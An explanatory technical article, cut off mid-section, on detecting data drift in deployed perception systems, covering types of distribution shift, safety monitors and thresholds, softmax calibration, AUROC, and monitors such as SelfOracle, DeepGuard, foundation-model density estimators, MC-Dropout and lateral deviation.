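# Detecting data drift in deployed perception systems with black-box and white-box confidence metrics

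## Drift, safety monitors and confidence metrics

A perception model turns sensor readings into information a machine or a person can act on, such as where the lane runs, whether the shape ahead is a pedestrian, or whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. Most are now neural networks, which engineers train on a large set of examples and then install in a car, an aircraft or a hospital. Good results on those examples give some assurance about how the model will perform on similar data, but much less about other data. *Data drift* is a lasting change in the data a model receives after installation, relative to its training data or some other reference set. The arrival of winter, a clouded lens or a hospital's new scanner can all cause it.

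Drift is a problem mainly because usually nobody checks a deployed model's answers. The correct answer for a camera frame, its *label*, is available only if a person annotates the frame later. Engineers therefore add a *safety monitor*, a second component that runs alongside the model and raises an alarm when the model may be unreliable. The monitor uses a *confidence metric*, a number meant to indicate how far to rely on the model at that moment. Most of the difficulty lies in whether this number actually tracks the model's errors.

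### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write *x* for an input, *y* for its correct label, and p(x, y) for how often the pair turns up. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting this joint distribution:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

The standard types of shift differ in which factor moves and which stays put.

In a **covariate shift**, the input distribution p(x) changes while the relation from input to label, p(y|x), does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Brightness and contrast change, but the correct label for a pedestrian stays the same. The review also lists blurred cameras, heavier rain than the designers allowed for, and a car built for American roads being driven in Britain.

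In a **label shift**, the mix of labels p(y) changes but the appearance of each class p(x|y) does not. Suppose a car's network tells bicycles from motorcycles, and only 1 two-wheeler in 100 on the training roads was a bicycle. A certain blurred outline is produced by 10 per cent of bicycles and 1 per cent of motorcycles. On the training roads, that outline is a bicycle about 9 per cent of the time, so "motorcycle" is the sensible answer. In a city where half the two-wheelers are bicycles, the same outline is a bicycle 91 per cent of the time, so "motorcycle" is usually wrong even though neither class looks any different. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) give a medical example in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, where a pneumonia classifier built in August on data with 0.1 per cent positive cases returns 5 per cent positives in January. Their mathematics requires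 that every class in the new data also occurred in training. Hodge and colleagues use the term more loosely and illustrate it with a new class.

In a **concept shift**, the input distribution p(x) stays the same, but the distribution of correct outputs for a given input, p(y|x), changes. For example, if a government lowers the default speed limit on unsigned streets from 50 to 30 km/h, a network that infers the speed limit from the street scene receives the same kind of images as before, but the correct output for unsigned streets is now 30 km/h.

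A fixed network that receives the same images produces the same outputs and internal values, so no metric computed from any of these can detect this last case. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) tested a composite of label-free indicators on roughly 590,000 payment transactions with artificially injected drift. The composite detected covariate and mixed drift in every monitoring window but missed concept drift that left the inputs unchanged. Detecting that kind of drift requires labels or some outside source of information, such as the new traffic law.

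### Strange inputs, changed streams, wrong answers

Out-of-distribution detection tests whether a single input is unlike the training data. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a 2025 paper, frames this as a hypothesis test that computes a statistic φ(x) from the input and classifies the input as *out-of-distribution* if φ(x) falls below a threshold *k*. A plastic bag that blows across the lens for a second should trip such a test, but it is not drift.

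Detecting a change in a data stream requires many inputs at once. The usual method is to compare a window of recent data with a reference set using a statistical test. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for instance, measures the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. A stream can change even when every item in it is familiar, as in the bicycle example, where only the share of bicycles changes.

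Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested shift detection on aerial photographs. They trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on one collection and then tested it on another with matching classes. Accuracy fell from 98.21 to 84.37 per cent. Tests on windows of 16, 32 or 64 images generally detected the change more often as the window grew, but larger windows take longer to fill. Scores for single images were available immediately but separated the two collections only moderately well. The drop in accuracy cannot be attributed to one type of shift because the collections differ in several ways at once, as real deployments tend to.

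The operator wants to know whether the model is now wrong more often. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish three tasks: checking that the system is within its specified operating conditions, rejecting inputs unlike the training data, and detecting inputs on which this particular model fails. The first two do not settle the operator's question. The researchers regard unfamiliarity as at best a rough proxy for error, because a network may handle some unfamiliar inputs well and fail on familiar ones.

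*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) made the same criticism earlier and more sharply. In its experiments, excellent scores at detecting unfamiliar data could give a false impression of safety, and ranking monitors by those scores did not identify the one that best caught errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the resulting standard that a good monitor rejects incorrect predictions and accepts correct ones, wherever the input came from.

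*Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) shows most clearly how wide the gap between detected drift and lost accuracy can be, although it studies radio, not images. The monitored network estimates how a radio channel distorts a signal. The experimenters set their drift detectors to a 5 per cent false alarm rate on one familiar type of channel, then switched to a type absent from training. The network stayed accurate, with a squared error between 0.99 and 1.09 times the familiar level. Yet a detector that used the network's activations, the values inside its hidden layers, flagged 59 per cent of the windows. It also missed a real loss of accuracy that mobility caused on the familiar channel.

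Over all the conditions in that experiment, the activation detector raised alarms in 58 per cent of harmful windows and 34 per cent of harmless ones. A detector that compared inputs barely distinguished the two, with alarms in 38 and 31 per cent. For a monitor aimed at the estimation error itself, the rates were 82 and 9 per cent. Averaging over five windows raised the activation and input detectors' alarm rates on harmless data to 60 and 53 per cent respectively. A working drift detector should behave this way, because the harmless data had really changed and more data made the change easier to detect.

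### The monitor, its threshold and the fallback

Safety monitors work in much the same way in a car and in a clinic. The monitor computes a confidence metric from the model's input, its output, its internals or the behaviour of the whole machine, and compares the value with a threshold. If the value is on the wrong side, the monitor raises an alarm and a fallback takes over. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) write in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* that the driving system in a highly automated car should then disengage and hand control to a human, or start some other fail-safe mechanism. For a slow drift, it may be more sensible to collect new data, label some of it and retrain the model.

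Setting the threshold is difficult because there are no examples of future failures. Stocco and Calzana (2019) point out in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* that if engineers knew the unexpected conditions in advance, they would use them to train a better network. Their monitor, SelfOracle, therefore learns only from *nominal conditions*, the ones the driving network was trained for. It records the confidence metric during normal driving, fits a probability distribution to the values, and sets the threshold so that the expected false alarm rate stays below a chosen level, such as 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000.

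Even with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 frames, a monitor that judges each frame separately would raise a false alarm every 50 seconds on average for a camera that delivers 20 frames a second. A stricter alarm threshold reduces false alarms but makes the monitor miss more real failures.

A nominal threshold fixes how often the monitor disturbs ordinary driving, but only while that driving resembles the data the engineers collected. It does not determine what share of failures the monitor will catch or how it will behave in new but harmless conditions. In the radio experiment, the activation detector's threshold was set to give 5 per cent false alarms on the familiar channel, but the detector flagged 59 per cent of the windows on the new, harmless one.

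### Black-box, data-box and white-box access

Monitors differ in what they need to get at. Three levels of access are in use:

| Access | What the monitor can use | Example of a metric |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's inputs and outputs, and the machine's behaviour | A car's distance from its ideal path |
| Data-box | All of that, plus the model's training data | How badly a second network, fitted to the training images, copies a new image |
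| White-box | The model's activations or weights, or the freedom to alter or retrain it | The spread of answers when random units are switched off |

Authors classify metrics differently. Stocco and Calzana call SelfOracle black-box because it does not access the driving network. But it fits an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, to the driving network's training images, and uses the *reconstruction error* as its metric. Grewal and colleagues note in a footnote that "data-box" would be more accurate, but keep "black-box" for simplicity. In their looser but convenient usage, a metric is black-box if computing it requires no access to the network's internals, and white-box if it requires such access or the ability to modify or retrain the network.

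A second disagreement is over whether a classifier's outputs count as black-box or white-box information. Stocco and Calzana list class probabilities among white-box measures, while Lipton and colleagues call a classifier a black box because they use only its predictions. On the looser usage, Lipton and colleagues are right, provided the supplier exposes the probabilities, but a sealed product may return only the predicted class.

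A black-box monitor works with any network, even after a change of architecture. However, the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) warns that two networks trained on the same data may not learn the same features, so an autoencoder may do well on an image that the driving network does poorly on. If the driving network itself has a fault, for example from poor training, a monitor that looks only at the images cannot detect it. Access to the network's internals makes such a fault visible, at least in principle. But the survey finds no agreement on which layer to read or what to compute from it, and reports that results vary between datasets.

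### Softmax confidence, entropy and calibration

The cheapest confidence metric comes with the classifier. For each of its classes the network computes a raw score, a *logit* z, and the *softmax* function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Take three classes, car, cyclist and pedestrian, with logits (2, 1, 0). The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, their sum is 11.11, and division gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest of them, 0.67, is the *maximum softmax probability*, and people often call it simply the network's confidence. *Entropy* summarises the whole list:

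$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The entropy here is 0.83 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. High entropy means low confidence. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and its maximum for three classes is ln 3, about 1.10.

Tripling the logits to (6, 3, 0) raises the car's probability to 0.95 and lowers the entropy to 0.21. The network still predicts "car" because the order of the classes has not changed. Tripling the logits for every image would greatly increase average confidence without changing any predictions, so accuracy would stay the same. A monitor that raises an alarm when confidence falls below 0.9 would flag this image before the tripling but not afterwards.

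What has changed is *calibration*, the match between confidence and accuracy. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, gives the usual definition: of all the predictions made with confidence *p*, a fraction *p* should be correct. To measure the mismatch, one sorts *n* predictions into bins B₁ to B_M by confidence and computes the *expected calibration error*:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

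If the network is right on 67 per cent of images like the one above, its calibration error in that bin is zero with the original logits and 0.95 − 0.67 = 0.28 with the tripled ones.

The standard fix is *temperature scaling*, which divides all logits by one number T before the softmax, with T chosen on held-out labelled data. In the example, dividing the tripled logits by T = 3 restores the 0.67. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this leaves classification accuracy unchanged. Accuracy can't change because dividing all logits by the same positive number preserves their order.

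The mismatch is common in real networks. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that design and training choices common at the time could worsen calibration even while they reduced classification error. A temperature chosen on nominal data is not guaranteed to calibrate confidence on drifted data, and choosing a new one requires labels for that data, which are missing. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* observed that both accuracy and calibration deteriorate under shift, but it also found some newer model families whose calibration decayed so slowly that the loss of accuracy probably matters more in practice. Softmax confidence can therefore still be useful under drift, but how useful it is depends on the network, and nothing in the formula forces confidence down when accuracy falls.

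A network that outputs a steering angle has no softmax scores to use as a measure of confidence. Other methods estimate its uncertainty, for example from the spread of outputs over repeated runs with randomly disabled units (*MC-Dropout*) or from the disagreement among separately trained copies (a *deep ensemble*). *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in what the sensor observes, such as glare that hides the lane marking. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from what the network has not learned, such as how a road looks under snow. Further training can reduce epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty.

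### Precision, recall, false alarm rate and AUROC

To judge a monitor one needs a test set in which the failures are known. Take 1,000 short windows of driving, 50 of which end with the car leaving the road, and a monitor that produces these counts:

| | Failure follows | No failure follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

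*Recall* is the share of failures that set off an alarm (40 of 50, or 80 per cent). *Precision* is the share of alarms that precede a failure (40 of 135, or about 30 per cent). The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless windows with an alarm (95 of 950, or 10 per cent). This rate is easily confused with the share of alarms that are false, which in the same table is 70 per cent.

Precision depends heavily on how rare failures are. If only 5 windows in 1,000 end in failure, and recall and the false alarm rate stay the same, the monitor raises 4 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, and precision falls to 4 per cent. Precision will therefore be higher on test sets in which engineers deliberately provoke failures than on ordinary roads.

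All three numbers are computed at a single threshold. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots recall against false alarm rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure case gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe case, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

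The AUROC of a monitor whose only scores are "alarm" and "no alarm" can be computed from the table. There are 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs of one failure and one safe window. The failure has the higher score in 40 × 855 = 34,200 of them, and another 12,350 are ties, which count as half, or 6,175. The AUROC is therefore 40,375 / 47,500 = 0.85. Because only the order of the scores matters, a badly calibrated metric can still have a high AUROC. With two classes, for example, tripling every logit does not change the order of the confidence scores, so the AUROC stays the same.

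An AUROC is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a positive case. Almansour and Tonguz report an AUROC of 0.724 for maximum softmax probability on their aerial photographs, with a false alarm rate of 83 per cent at the threshold that gives 95 per cent recall. They counted every picture from the unfamiliar collection as a positive, including the 84.37 per cent that ResNet-18 classified correctly. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar pictures, with an AUROC of 1, would therefore have raised about five in six of its alarms on correct classifications.

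## SelfOracle: reconstruction error of camera images as a confidence score

SelfOracle is a safety monitor for cars steered by a neural network that takes a camera image of the road and outputs a steering angle. The network learns by *behavioural cloning*, in which a person drives while the car records each image with the person's steering angle, and training adjusts the network until its angles match. A single angle is hard to judge as wrong because a car can take a bend a little wide and recover. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues therefore define failure as a collision or a departure from the road, and try to predict it from the camera images alone.

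### From camera image to alarm

The central component of SelfOracle is an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image *x* into a short list of numbers, and its decoder turns that list back into an image *x′*. The list is far too short to hold every pixel, so the decoder is likely to produce a good copy only if the image resembles the training images, which here all come from drives in sunshine. The copy of an image taken in heavy rain should be noticeably worse.

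The reconstruction error is the mean squared difference between the two images, over width W, height H and C colour channels:

$$e = \frac{1}{WHC}\sum_{i,j,c}\bigl(x_{i,j,c}-x'_{i,j,c}\bigr)^2$$

Even nominal images have some error, and it varies from scene to scene, so engineers have to decide how large an error is suspicious. They could simply take the value that 1 per cent of the nominal errors exceed. Stocco and colleagues consider this unreliable because high errors are rare in nominal data. Above the largest recorded error, the estimated false alarm rate would be exactly zero. They instead fit a smooth curve to the errors, the *gamma distribution*, which covers only positive values and has a long right tail:

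$$f(e) = \frac{\beta^{\alpha}}{\Gamma(\alpha)}\,e^{\alpha-1}\exp(-\beta e)$$

The shape α and the rate β determine the curve, whose mean is α/β, and the constant Γ(α) makes the total probability 1. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the α and β under which the recorded errors are most probable. If F(e) is the probability of an error no larger than *e*, and ε is the false alarm rate the engineers will accept, the threshold is

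$$\theta = F^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)$$

One of the autoencoders gave α = 15 and β = 392 for DAVE-2, a steering network from Nvidia, so the mean error is 15/392, or about 0.038. The threshold is about 0.065 for a false alarm rate of 1 per cent and about 0.056 for 5 per cent.

The gamma curve matches the histogram of errors well, which is enough for setting the threshold, but the theoretical argument for it is shaky. The argument is that if each pixel's error is normally distributed, the sum of the squared errors approximately follows a gamma distribution. However, a shape of 15 corresponds to about 30 independent, equally noisy pixels, and a camera image has thousands. Most of the variation probably comes from differences between scenes, which affect many pixels at once.

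A camera that delivers 13 frames a second produces 46,800 frames an hour, so at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate about 470 of them would exceed the threshold on an ordinary sunny drive. SelfOracle therefore compares the threshold with the average of the last *k* errors. With *k* = 10, a normal error of 0.038 and a threshold of 0.065, a single bad frame with an error of 0.2 raises the average only to 0.054, which causes no alarm. If the error rises to 0.08 and stays there, the average crosses the threshold after seven frames, or about half a second.

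Averaging helps less when neighbouring frames have similar errors. If the autoencoder always reconstructs a particular bend badly, the errors for all frames in that bend will exceed the threshold, and so will their average.

### Seventy-two simulated drives

Public driving datasets contain no crashes, so Stocco and colleagues used a simulator from Udacity, an online education company. The simulator came with two tracks, and they added a third. They drove ten laps on each in sunshine, at up to 30 miles an hour, and collected 124,638 images. They trained three publicly available driving networks, DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur, on the images from the central camera. The first two steer from the current image, while Chauffeur uses the 100 preceding ones. All three could drive several laps in sunshine without failing.

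The test had eight conditions: sunshine, a day-night cycle, rain, snow, fog, and the day-night cycle combined with each kind of weather. The weather grew heavier and then lighter in a 60-second loop. Three networks, three tracks and eight conditions make 72 simulations, each two laps long. After each failure, the simulator put the car back on the road and the drive continued. The full dataset contains 765 failures.

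To score the monitor, Stocco and colleagues cut the recordings into windows of 30 frames, about three seconds each. They set aside the last 50 frames before a failure, just over four seconds, as a *reaction period* in which a driver or fallback system would have to act. The 30 frames before that formed the *failure window*, where an alarm counted as a correct prediction. They also left out the 60 frames after each failure, while the car recovered. Most other windows counted as harmless. Failures in quick succession did not each get their own window, and 526 failure windows remained.

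Stocco and colleagues tried four autoencoders: a simple one with a single hidden layer, a deep one with five, a convolutional one that processes the image in small overlapping patches, and a variational one that encodes an image as a probability distribution over codes. A fifth variant used an LSTM, a network with a memory, to predict each frame from the preceding ones and took the prediction error as its metric. As a baseline, they used DeepRoad, an older method that measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. They wrote their own version of DeepRoad because its code was not public.

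| Method | AUROC | Recall, 5% setting | False alarms, 5% setting | False alarms in sunshine, 5% setting | Recall, 1% setting | False alarms, 1% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.924 | 77% | 12% | 4.6% | 56% | 5% |
| Simple autoencoder | 0.907 | 72% | 11% | 5.2% | 60% | 5% |
| Deep autoencoder | 0.911 | 56% | 6% | 4.5% | 11% | 1% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.864 | 4% | 0.5% | 2.2% | 0% | 0% |
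| LSTM | 0.915 | 10% | 0.7% | 0% | 4% | 0.2% |
| DeepRoad | 0.799 | 33% | 10% | 5.4% | 21% | 6% |

In its headline result, SelfOracle predicted 77 per cent of failures with the false alarm rate set to 5 per cent; the measured rate in sunshine was 4.6 per cent. The introduction to the 2019 version wrongly pairs the 77 per cent with a 1 per cent false alarm rate in nominal conditions. At the 1 per cent setting, the same autoencoder caught 56 per cent of failures. At lower settings, recall fell almost to zero, so the monitor would have been useless in these tests at the rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 that Stocco and colleagues offer as examples.

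The LSTM ranked windows almost as well as the variational autoencoder, with an AUROC of 0.915, yet it caught only 10 per cent of failures. Its threshold was too high, since it gave no false alarms in sunshine, where the fitted curve predicted 5 per cent. A good AUROC is little help to engineers who cannot find a good threshold from nominal data alone.

### Repeated alarms and warning time

The false alarm rates in the table understate how often the monitor was in alarm, because Stocco and colleagues excluded consecutive false alarms from the count. They assumed that the first alarm would start a fallback and that alarms straight after it would make no difference.

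The published counts allow a rough estimate of how many windows this rule removed. The convolutional autoencoder raised no alarms at the 1 per cent setting, so its results cover all 16,242 harmless windows. The variational autoencoder's results at the 5 per cent setting cover only 8,649. If the missing 7,593 windows were all repeated false alarms, as the rule implies, the monitor was in alarm during about 53 per cent of harmless windows, compared with the reported 12 per cent. The same calculation for the variational autoencoder at the 1 per cent setting gives 31 per cent.

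Some of these alarms may have been early rather than wrong, because an alarm more than about seven seconds before a crash counts as false. Even so, the warning would have been active for much of a drive in the simulated bad weather.

This also affects the claim that SelfOracle can predict failures up to six seconds ahead. Stocco and colleagues repeated the analysis with longer reaction periods. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all levels of recall, declined only slightly, even at 60 frames, or around six seconds. They were surprised, and warn that the result may be partly due to the tracks, which always contained a fairly high level of smoothly changing bad weather. If heavy rain lasts for many seconds, a rain detector will give an early warning of any crash that happens in it. The six-second warning may therefore reflect the simulator's 60-second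 weather loop more than any sign of the particular failure. A sudden change, such as driving out of a tunnel into low sun, might come with no early warning.

SelfOracle's alarms had no effect on the simulated car. *DeepGuard* (Hussain, Ali and Hong, 2021) added interventions in the same simulator. The system warns the driver when the reconstruction error passes 0.055, also slows the car at 0.059, and from 0.069 can brake to a stop and hand over control. With a variational autoencoder, recall was 80 per cent for Epoch, 84 per cent for DAVE-2 and 94 per cent for Chauffeur, and the interventions prevented 88 to 91 per cent of the predicted failures.

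Hussain and colleagues conclude that DeepGuard outperforms SelfOracle, but their comparison does not establish this. They took SelfOracle's figures from its paper and computed DeepGuard's from new recordings, which contained a different number of failures. The prevention rate is also hard to interpret, because nobody can observe whether a car that braked to a stop would otherwise have crashed.

### An autoencoder is not the driving network

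SelfOracle's main weakness is that it judges how well a driving network steers by how well a separate autoencoder reconstructs the camera image. Both networks learn from the same drives, but the autoencoder must reproduce the sky, the trees and the texture of the asphalt, while the driving network mainly needs the shape of the road and may ignore the rest.

Snow on the trees can cause a false alarm because it changes many pixels and raises the reconstruction error, even if the edges of the road remain clear and the car steers well. False alarms rose from 4.6 per cent in sunshine to 12 per cent in other conditions. Stocco and colleagues similarly attribute this increase to the altered tracks looking very different even where the weather was too mild to cause a failure.

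Reconstruction error can also miss failures, because it is averaged over the whole image and a small but important change barely affects it. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an object covers 1 per cent of the image, getting every pixel of that object completely wrong raises the mean error only from 0.038 to about 0.048, which is still below the 0.065 threshold. An autoencoder may also reconstruct an unfamiliar image well, for instance because fog has removed most of the detail. At the 5 per cent setting, the variational autoencoder missed 121 of the 526 failure windows.

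A monitor that uses only camera images cannot account for how robust the driving network is. Chauffeur handled the altered weather much better than the other two networks, with failures in 1.4 per cent of its windows, compared with 4.4 per cent for DAVE-2 and 5.3 per cent for Epoch. Yet if repeated alarms are counted, the variational autoencoder signalled an alarm in about half of the harmless windows for each network (55 per cent for Chauffeur, 54 per cent for DAVE-2 and 48 per cent for Epoch). Its precision was 20 per cent for Chauffeur and about 33 per cent for the other two.

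All three networks drove reliably in sunshine, so the test could not reveal failures on familiar roads. If a network had learned to take one sunny bend badly, the autoencoder would probably reconstruct images of that bend well and raise no alarm.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by retraining the autoencoder on harmless new conditions. *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) notes that Stocco and others later worked on this. The alternative is to measure the driving network's own uncertainty. Grewal and colleagues compared the two approaches and found that uncertainty methods such as deep ensembles did better.

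### Foundation-model encoders in place of the autoencoder

Newer image-only monitors replace the autoencoder with a *vision foundation model*, a large network already trained on a huge and varied collection of images. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) tested four such models. The monitor uses the model's encoder to turn each training image into a list of numbers, its *features*, then estimates how densely the training images fill each region of this feature space. A new image in a sparse region counts as unfamiliar.

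The most successful density estimator was a *normalizing flow*, an invertible network *g* that learns to map the training features onto a standard normal distribution. The density at a new feature vector *f* is

$$p(f) = \mathcal{N}\bigl(g(f);\,0,\,I\bigr)\,\bigl|\det J_g(f)\bigr|$$

The first factor is small when *g* maps *f* far from the centre. The second, the determinant of the matrix of *g*'s derivatives, corrects for how much *g* stretches or compresses the space around *f*.

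Keser and colleagues fitted the monitor to Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from German cities. The best encoder came from Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from text descriptions. Combined with a normalizing flow, it reached an AUROC of 0.95 in separating ordinary street scenes from scenes with real debris on the road. The AUROC was 0.99 for artificially inserted objects and rounded to 1.00 for synthetic rain and moderately thick synthetic fog.

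Subtler changes were harder to detect. At a threshold that accepts 95 per cent of familiar images, the monitor missed 36 per cent of images with thin synthetic fog and 35 per cent of those in a real rain dataset. Keser and colleagues explain that the real rain images mostly show wet roads after the rain has stopped.

The same density estimators, applied to the codes of autoencoders trained on Cityscapes, achieved a best AUROC of 0.77 on road debris and only 0.63 on synthetic rain. Richer features evidently help a great deal. This experiment does not test SelfOracle directly, because SelfOracle uses the autoencoder's reconstruction error rather than its codes.

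All of these scores measure whether an image is unfamiliar. Keser and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar images also cause errors. They trained three networks on Cityscapes to label every pixel of a street scene, then ran them on images from Indian roads. They scored the results by *mean intersection over union*, which is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the area the two cover together, averaged over classes. One network scored 43.6 per cent on all images, 46.9 per cent on the half that the monitor rated most familiar, and 49.4 per cent on the most familiar quarter. The other two networks improved by similar amounts.

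The monitor's score therefore contains information about errors, but the system would have to reject three quarters of its images to gain less than six points. Keser and colleagues did not compare this with filtering by the network's own confidence, which would have shown whether the foundation model adds anything to a metric that takes much less compute.

Processing speed matters in a car. On a data-centre graphics processor, the encoder that detected changes best handled about 16 full-resolution images a second, barely enough for a slow camera. The fastest handled about 64 but detected changes less well. Keser and colleagues suggest checking only every *n*th frame or shrinking the images. The method in the 2025 preprint also needs a few familiar and unfamiliar samples to set the alarm threshold, whereas SelfOracle needs only familiar ones.

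### A monitor for camera degradation

Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, gives up the idea of learning only from good images. His monitor learns to recognise twelve specific problems, among them fog, glare, motion blur and a partly covered lens. Aher adds them artificially to ordinary driving images, so the correct severity of each is known. For a new image, the network estimates a severity *sᵢ* between 0 and 1 for each problem, and a formula combines them into a health index:

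$$H = \prod_{i=1}^{12}(1-s_i)^{a_i}$$

The exponents *aᵢ* are weights that Aher chose according to how dangerous he considers each problem. The weight is 1.84 for a covered lens and 0.76 for image compression. At a severity of 0.3, a covered lens alone lowers the index to 0.7^1.84, or 0.52, which Aher classes as critical. Compression of the same severity lowers it only to 0.76. Because the formula multiplies the terms, one severe fault that an average would hide can lower the whole index.

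Aher tested whether the index gives a warning before a standard object detector, YOLOv8, begins to fail. He increased the severity of each problem in steps of 0.1 and counted the detector as failing once its accuracy had dropped by a fifth. The detector failed under seven of the twelve problems, and each time the index fell below 0.8 first. The average lead was 0.47 units of severity. How much time that gives depends on how fast the problem worsens, since fog may take minutes to thicken by that much while mud can cover a lens in an instant.

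A simpler monitor, which measured how far an image's features lay from those of clean images, had a lead of only 0.19. That comparison favours Aher's monitor, because training and testing used the same twelve problems, which do not include dead pixels, a misaligned lens or a wiper in front of the camera. Aher reports a balanced accuracy of 84.2 per cent at recognising the weather in real photographs of fog, rain and snow, but he did not measure whether a low index went with more detection errors in those photographs.

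A long lead can also mean that the monitor is oversensitive. The longest lead, 0.9, was for image compression. Severity ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, so the warning must have come at a severity of 0.1 or lower, where Aher's own formula gives a health index of at least 0.92. The monitor had overestimated the damage, and this error improved its test result by lengthening the lead.

The index also fell below the warning threshold for the five problems under which the detector never failed. For this detector, those warnings were false alarms like SelfOracle's, because the image had changed without making the network fail. The clearest case is defocus blur. As the blur increased, the health index fell while the detector's accuracy tended to rise, with a correlation of −0.91 between index and accuracy.

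## Two drift detectors for a lane-keeping car: dropout uncertainty and lateral deviation

SelfOracle raises many false alarms because the driving network may still handle an image well when the autoencoder reconstructs it poorly. One way to identify these false alarms is to check how the car is driving whenever the image monitor raises an alarm. Stocco and Tonella tried this in a workshop paper, *Towards Anomaly Detectors that Learn Continuously* (2020), and then on a larger scale in a journal article, *Confidence-driven weighted retraining for predicting safety-critical failures in autonomous driving systems* (2021).

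Suppose the reconstruction error exceeds its threshold on a shaded bend, but the driving network's steering is steady and the car stays in the middle of the road. The alarm is then a *likely false alarm*. Stocco and Tonella treat the image as new nominal data and retrain the autoencoder on it so that similar images stop raising alarms. This needs no labels, because an autoencoder's correct output is its input image. Retraining the driving network would require the correct steering angle for each image, which is hard or even impossible to judge from a single picture.

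Some images that raise alarms show scenes that are rare in the training data, such as an unusual bend on a sunny track. Others show new conditions that the car can handle, such as light rain. The autoencoder should learn to reconstruct both kinds, but not images of conditions in which the car is about to crash. Reconstruction error may be high in all three cases, so Stocco and Tonella added a second metric to tell them apart. They tested a white-box metric computed from inside the driving network and a black-box metric based on the car's position on the road.

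### MC-Dropout: the spread of 128 steering angles

Dropout began as a training technique. At each training step, the software sets the outputs of some randomly chosen units to zero, which keeps the network from relying too heavily on a few of them. Engineers normally switch dropout off after training, so the same image always produces the same steering angle. MC-Dropout leaves it on and runs each image through the network many times. Because each pass uses a different random selection of units, the angles differ slightly. From *T* passes with angles ŷ₁ to ŷ_T, one computes the mean and the variance:

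$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t^{\,2} - \mu^2$$

The car steers by the mean μ, and the variance σ² measures the uncertainty. With only four passes, angles of 2, 3, 3 and 4 degrees have a mean of 3 and a variance of 0.5. Angles of −4, 1, 5 and 10 degrees also have a mean of 3, but their variance is 26.5. The car would steer identically in both cases, and only the variance indicates that something may be wrong in the second.

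*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) showed that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference, which keeps a probability distribution over all the networks that could explain the training data instead of choosing one. Each random pass therefore acts roughly like a draw from that distribution. Networks that all fit the training data should agree on similar images and may disagree on unfamiliar ones, so high variance is meant to indicate epistemic uncertainty. However, the theory does not guarantee disagreement on every image that the car will handle badly.

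Stocco and Tonella use 128 MC-Dropout passes, following *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal, 2018). That number matched the batch size, the number of images the network processes together. MC-Dropout requires access to the driving network's design. Grewal and colleagues call it intrusive because engineers have to enable the dropout layers during driving, or add them if the network has none.

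### Lateral deviation: the distance from the ideal path

The black-box metric is *lateral deviation*, the car's distance from its ideal path, also known as *cross-track error* or CTE. The simulated tracks contain invisible waypoints, and the ideal path runs along the middle of the road because the human driver whom the network imitates drove there. Stocco and Tonella measure the distance from the car to the path between two consecutive waypoints. If the path between waypoints A and B is a straight line and the car's centre is at P, then on a flat map

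$$\mathrm{CTE} = \frac{\bigl|(B_x-A_x)(P_y-A_y)-(B_y-A_y)(P_x-A_x)\bigr|}{\sqrt{(B_x-A_x)^2+(B_y-A_y)^2}}$$

Straight lines between waypoints only approximate a curved road. With waypoints L metres apart on a bend of radius R metres, the line is up to about L²/(8R) metres from the true centre. For waypoints 10 metres apart and a radius of 20 metres, a perfectly driven car would show a deviation of about 0.6 metres halfway between waypoints.

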